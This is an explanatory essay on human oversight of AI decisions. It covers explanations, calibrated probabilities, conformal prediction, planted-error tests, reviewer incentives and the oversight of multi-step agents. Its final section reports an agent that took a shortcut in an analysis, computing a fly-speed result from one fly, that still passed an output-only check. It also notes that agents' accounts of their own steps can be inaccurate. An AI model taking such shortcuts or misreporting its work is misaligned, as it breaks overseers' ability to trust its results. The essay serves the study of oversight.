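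As evidence, the EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. The EDPS does not say what this was compared with, so the wrong recommendation itself may have caused some of the drop. The EDPS also recommends that systems be explainable, preferably by using models simple enough to understand directly. This is compatible with its warning, which is only that the assumption can mislead.

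Explanations also meet only one of an overseer's needs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. An explanation can add to an overseer's knowledge but can't give them the power to change the outcome. The EDPS describes a Polish algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories of support between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A clearer explanation would have done little for an adviser whose manager had prohibited overrides.

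### Reasons to explain that have nothing to do with the reviewer

An explanation can be worth having even if it never improves a reviewer's decisions. People who are refused a loan may want to contest the refusal, and the EDPS says organisations must explain decisions clearly enough for people to understand, review and challenge them. If the explanation mentions a missed payment, the applicant may be the only person who knows that the bank recorded it by mistake.

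Explanations can also help an auditor establish whether an error came from the data, the model or the reviewer. Developers can use them to find faults that affect many cases, such as the medical model's treatment of asthma as protective.

Faithfulness matters for all these purposes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can hide a model's failures. If a language model gives a plausible but false reason for refusing a loan, the applicant will contest the wrong point and the developer will look for the fault in the wrong place.

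None of these uses requires the reviewer to read the explanation before deciding. An organisation can store it with the case and give it to applicants, auditors and developers afterwards.

### What to show the reviewer

Withholding the explanation takes almost no effort, and it may be the better choice when reviewers can't check the reasons against the case. In the screening of competition entries, adding narrative explanations cancelled the benefit of the advice alone, but the model's reasons helped a great deal on the law-school questions. An organisation should therefore find out whether its reviewers can check the reasons before deciding whether to show them.

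Another option is to show a calibrated probability. A system is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be correct. This is useful to a reviewer who knows roughly how often they would be right alone. Probabilities seemed to help people catch errors on the visual puzzles but did not improve accuracy on the law-school questions, and Sterz and colleagues also describe the benefits of confidence scores as inconsistent. The main drawback is that the organisation has to check calibration on its own cases, and again whenever the model or the cases change.

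Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two difficult law-school questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice that could be good or bad, and answered again. A quarter of the displays were ordinary advice, and the others were:

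- a disclaimer that encouraged people to verify the advice;
- highlights on the words about which the model was uncertain;
- an "implicit answer", which gave guidance but left people to work out what the model was recommending.

These changes reduced false acceptance, but they also generally made people use good advice less. In signal detection terms, they mostly raised the threshold for following advice, which can be worthwhile if false acceptances do serious harm.

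Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to rely on the advice, and only on the law-school task. The experiment had just two law-school questions, so this is weak evidence for disclaimers in general. A disclaimer is very easy to add, though reviewers who see the same warning every day may stop reading it. The highlights had the least effect, and people viewed them less favourably. Bo and colleagues note that highlights can be hard to interpret, because a model's uncertainty may be about its wording rather than its argument.

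The implicit answer is a *forcing design*, which makes people think before they can follow the advice. It helped people stick to their own judgment on both tasks when they should have, but they took significantly longer. Other forcing designs delay the advice or ask for the person's own answer first, with the mixed results already described. If a design adds 30 seconds to each case, an organization that handles 1,000 cases a day needs more than eight extra hours of work daily.

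People's confidence also tended to rise more when they wrongly relied on the AI or themselves than when they chose correctly between the two. Reviewers' stated confidence is therefore a poor way to decide which cases need a second look.

Showing evidence for and against each option has less direct support. The best hint that it helps comes from the law-school result, where the model commented on all four options. If a model can argue fluently for either answer, showing both arguments at least lets the reviewer see this. But the display takes longer to read and could increase false rejections. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, reviewers would see a well-written argument for a wrong answer alongside the AI's correct one in nearly every case.

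An organisation can also send only uncertain cases to people. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, restricting people to the set has made the final decisions more accurate. The selective-automation policy for visual puzzles had a similar benefit in theory.

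The drawback is that nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. A 95% guarantee still allows the set to omit the right answer in about 50 of every 1,000 cases, and if the only answer in the set is wrong, no person sees it. The guarantee is also an average over cases like those the developers used to set it up, so it may fail on unfamiliar ones. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over control in unusual situations. An organisation can check a random sample of the automated decisions, but harm may already have occurred by then, and the sample may contain few people from small groups that the system treats badly.

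### A test with planted errors

Since the effect of a display depends so much on the task, an organisation has to test it on its own reviewers and cases. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Collect cases with known answers, and include many on which the AI's advice is wrong.
2. Randomly assign reviewers to bare advice or to advice with an explanation.
3. For each display, measure the share of wrong advice that reviewers accept and the share of correct advice that they reject.
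4. Use these rates to estimate how many errors of each kind would occur at the AI's real accuracy, and compare the results with the AI working alone.
5. Weight the errors by their cost.

A good AI makes too few errors to test human oversight, so the organisation has to plant some. An AI that is right 98% of the time makes 100 errors in 5,000 cases. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to get more. The organisation can alter correct outputs, which is easy but may produce mistakes unlike the AI's own, or it can reuse past errors that people have corrected, if it has enough of them. Past errors are also useful for testing explanations, because the AI's original explanations may still be on file. If the organisation alters an answer, it also has to produce a matching explanation, which may be more or less convincing than a real one.

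Suppose that reviewers in such a test see 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones with each display, and that each question has two options. With bare advice, they accept 40 of the wrong answers and reject 10 of the correct ones. With explanations, they accept 50 and reject 4. Bare advice looks slightly better, with 50 mistakes against 54. But if the AI is right 95% of the time in real use, the same rates give these results per 1,000 cases:

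| | False acceptances | False rejections | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| With an explanation | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| AI alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The AI alone makes the fewest errors, but all of them are false acceptances. It is the cheapest option if a false acceptance costs less than about 1.5 times as much as a false rejection. Advice with an explanation is cheapest between about 1.5 and 11 times, and advice without one is cheapest above that. An organisation that hasn't estimated these costs can't tell from the test which display to use.

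Small tests also give imprecise estimates of how often reviewers accept AI errors. If reviewers accept 5 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at which they accept errors runs from roughly 19% to 81%. If they accept 50 of 100, it runs from roughly 40% to 60%. Reviewers who accept none of 30 planted errors could still have a true rate of up to about 12%.

Comparing two displays takes even more data. The difference in the example, 40 of 100 errors accepted with one display and 50 of 100 with the other, could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the organisation would need about 390 decisions on planted errors for each display.

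These figures hold only if the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same reviewer tend to be alike. If ten reviewers judge ten planted errors each, and the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer is 0.1, their 100 decisions provide only as much information as about 53 independent ones. Showing all the reviewers the same ten errors would make the result even less certain, since those errors might be unusually easy or hard to spot.

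Organisations can't rely on approval rates alone, because these don't show whether reviewers catch the AI's errors. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If such a system were right 95% of the time, officers could produce this figure by overriding all 50 errors in every 1,000 recommendations, or by overriding 50 correct recommendations and missing every error. Setting a target for overrides wouldn't help, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting advice at random.

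Risk assessments are especially hard to check for accuracy. If the police protect someone whom the system rates as high-risk and no violence follows, the rating may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked.

### How planted errors change the reviewers

Planting errors can also make reviewers more alert. To keep screeners alert, airport security uses software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fake threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable times, then tells screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions.

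Planting errors is good for oversight but complicates measurement. If an AI is wrong on 1% of cases and the organisation plants errors in another 4%, reviewers meet errors about five times as often as they otherwise would. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of the AI's errors after the test than during it. They may also be more suspicious during the test and reject more correct advice than usual.

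One solution is to keep planting errors at the same rate indefinitely, so that the test conditions become the normal working conditions. The organisation then has to remove every planted error before it affects a real person. It also has to ensure that reviewers can't recognise the planted errors, or they may learn to catch those and miss the real ones.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Reviewers may also stop checking because it isn't worth their effort. Bastani and Cachon's contracting study, which Knowledge at Wharton summarises, examines what an organisation must pay to prevent this. If the organisation pays for every correct final answer, the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile implies that the payment must exceed the cost of the reviewer's effort divided by the AI's error rate.

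If the effort is worth 10 cents, the payment must exceed $1 when the AI is wrong once in ten cases, $10 when it is wrong once in a hundred, and $100 when it is wrong once in a thousand. The organisation has to pay this amount in nearly every case, because the AI gets nearly every case right without help.

Yin and colleagues prove that if reviewers' pay depends only on whether the final answers are correct, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds for any such payment formula, even if the organisation checks only a random sample of answers or rewards reviewers for agreeing with each other.

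Their solution is to pay a bonus for correcting planted errors. If 2% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of just over $5 makes it worthwhile to spend 10 cents' worth of effort on each case. This costs the organisation about 10 cents per case, no matter how rarely the AI itself makes mistakes.

In the model of Yin and colleagues, reviewers either correct an error or accept the AI's answer, and never reject a correct one. In a task with two options, a real reviewer could collect every bonus under this scheme by overriding every answer, so the organisation would also have to penalise false rejections. The theory assumes that reviewers weigh only pay against effort and know how often the AI fails. Real reviewers may care about doing the job well, although the Wharton article argues that professional norms alone won't sustain their attention. They may also misjudge the AI, and *The Scaling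 Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that such misjudgments affect how much effort they make and whether a better AI leads to better results.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, organisations facing the rising cost may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Its more attractive suggestion is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

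Even well-paid reviewers can check only a limited amount. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to prepare. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

### Agents that take many steps

The reviewers discussed so far judge one answer at a time, but AI agents plan and carry out many steps toward a goal, for example by running code or editing files. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh examine what it takes to oversee these agents. They observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary scientific tasks.

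A reviewer can make the same two errors at every step, approving a harmful action or blocking a sound one. But small error rates matter more when steps depend on each other. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete only about 60% of 50-step tasks without a mistake, if its mistakes are independent. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong steps raises this to about 78%, but has to review 50 steps for each task.

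Reading all of the agents' messages afterwards is hard too. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

A correct final answer is also less reassuring than it is for a single decision. In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have computed each fly's average speed and then averaged those values across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and would have passed a test that checked only the output. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

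Asking the agent why it acted is a poor way to find such faults. Passi and Singh note that a model's account of its own steps can be inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. This is the same problem as unfaithful narratives, but an agent takes many more steps that its account can get wrong.

The idea that explanations help when people can check them seems to carry over better. In another task, an agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. Like the line through the maze, the plot made one kind of mistake easy to see, but not every kind. An agent that shifted all its labels by one video frame could still produce a plausible plot.

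Passi and Singh recommend showing reviewers a few such cues instead of a complete log, and setting limits on an agent's actions before it starts work. They argue that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. Their evidence comes from close observation, mostly in one laboratory, and they did not measure how often reviewers approved bad steps or blocked good ones. An organisation could measure this with a planted-error test by hiding some of the faults in the middle of a task, leaving the final output looking right, and recording whether reviewers notice before the agent does anything irreversible.
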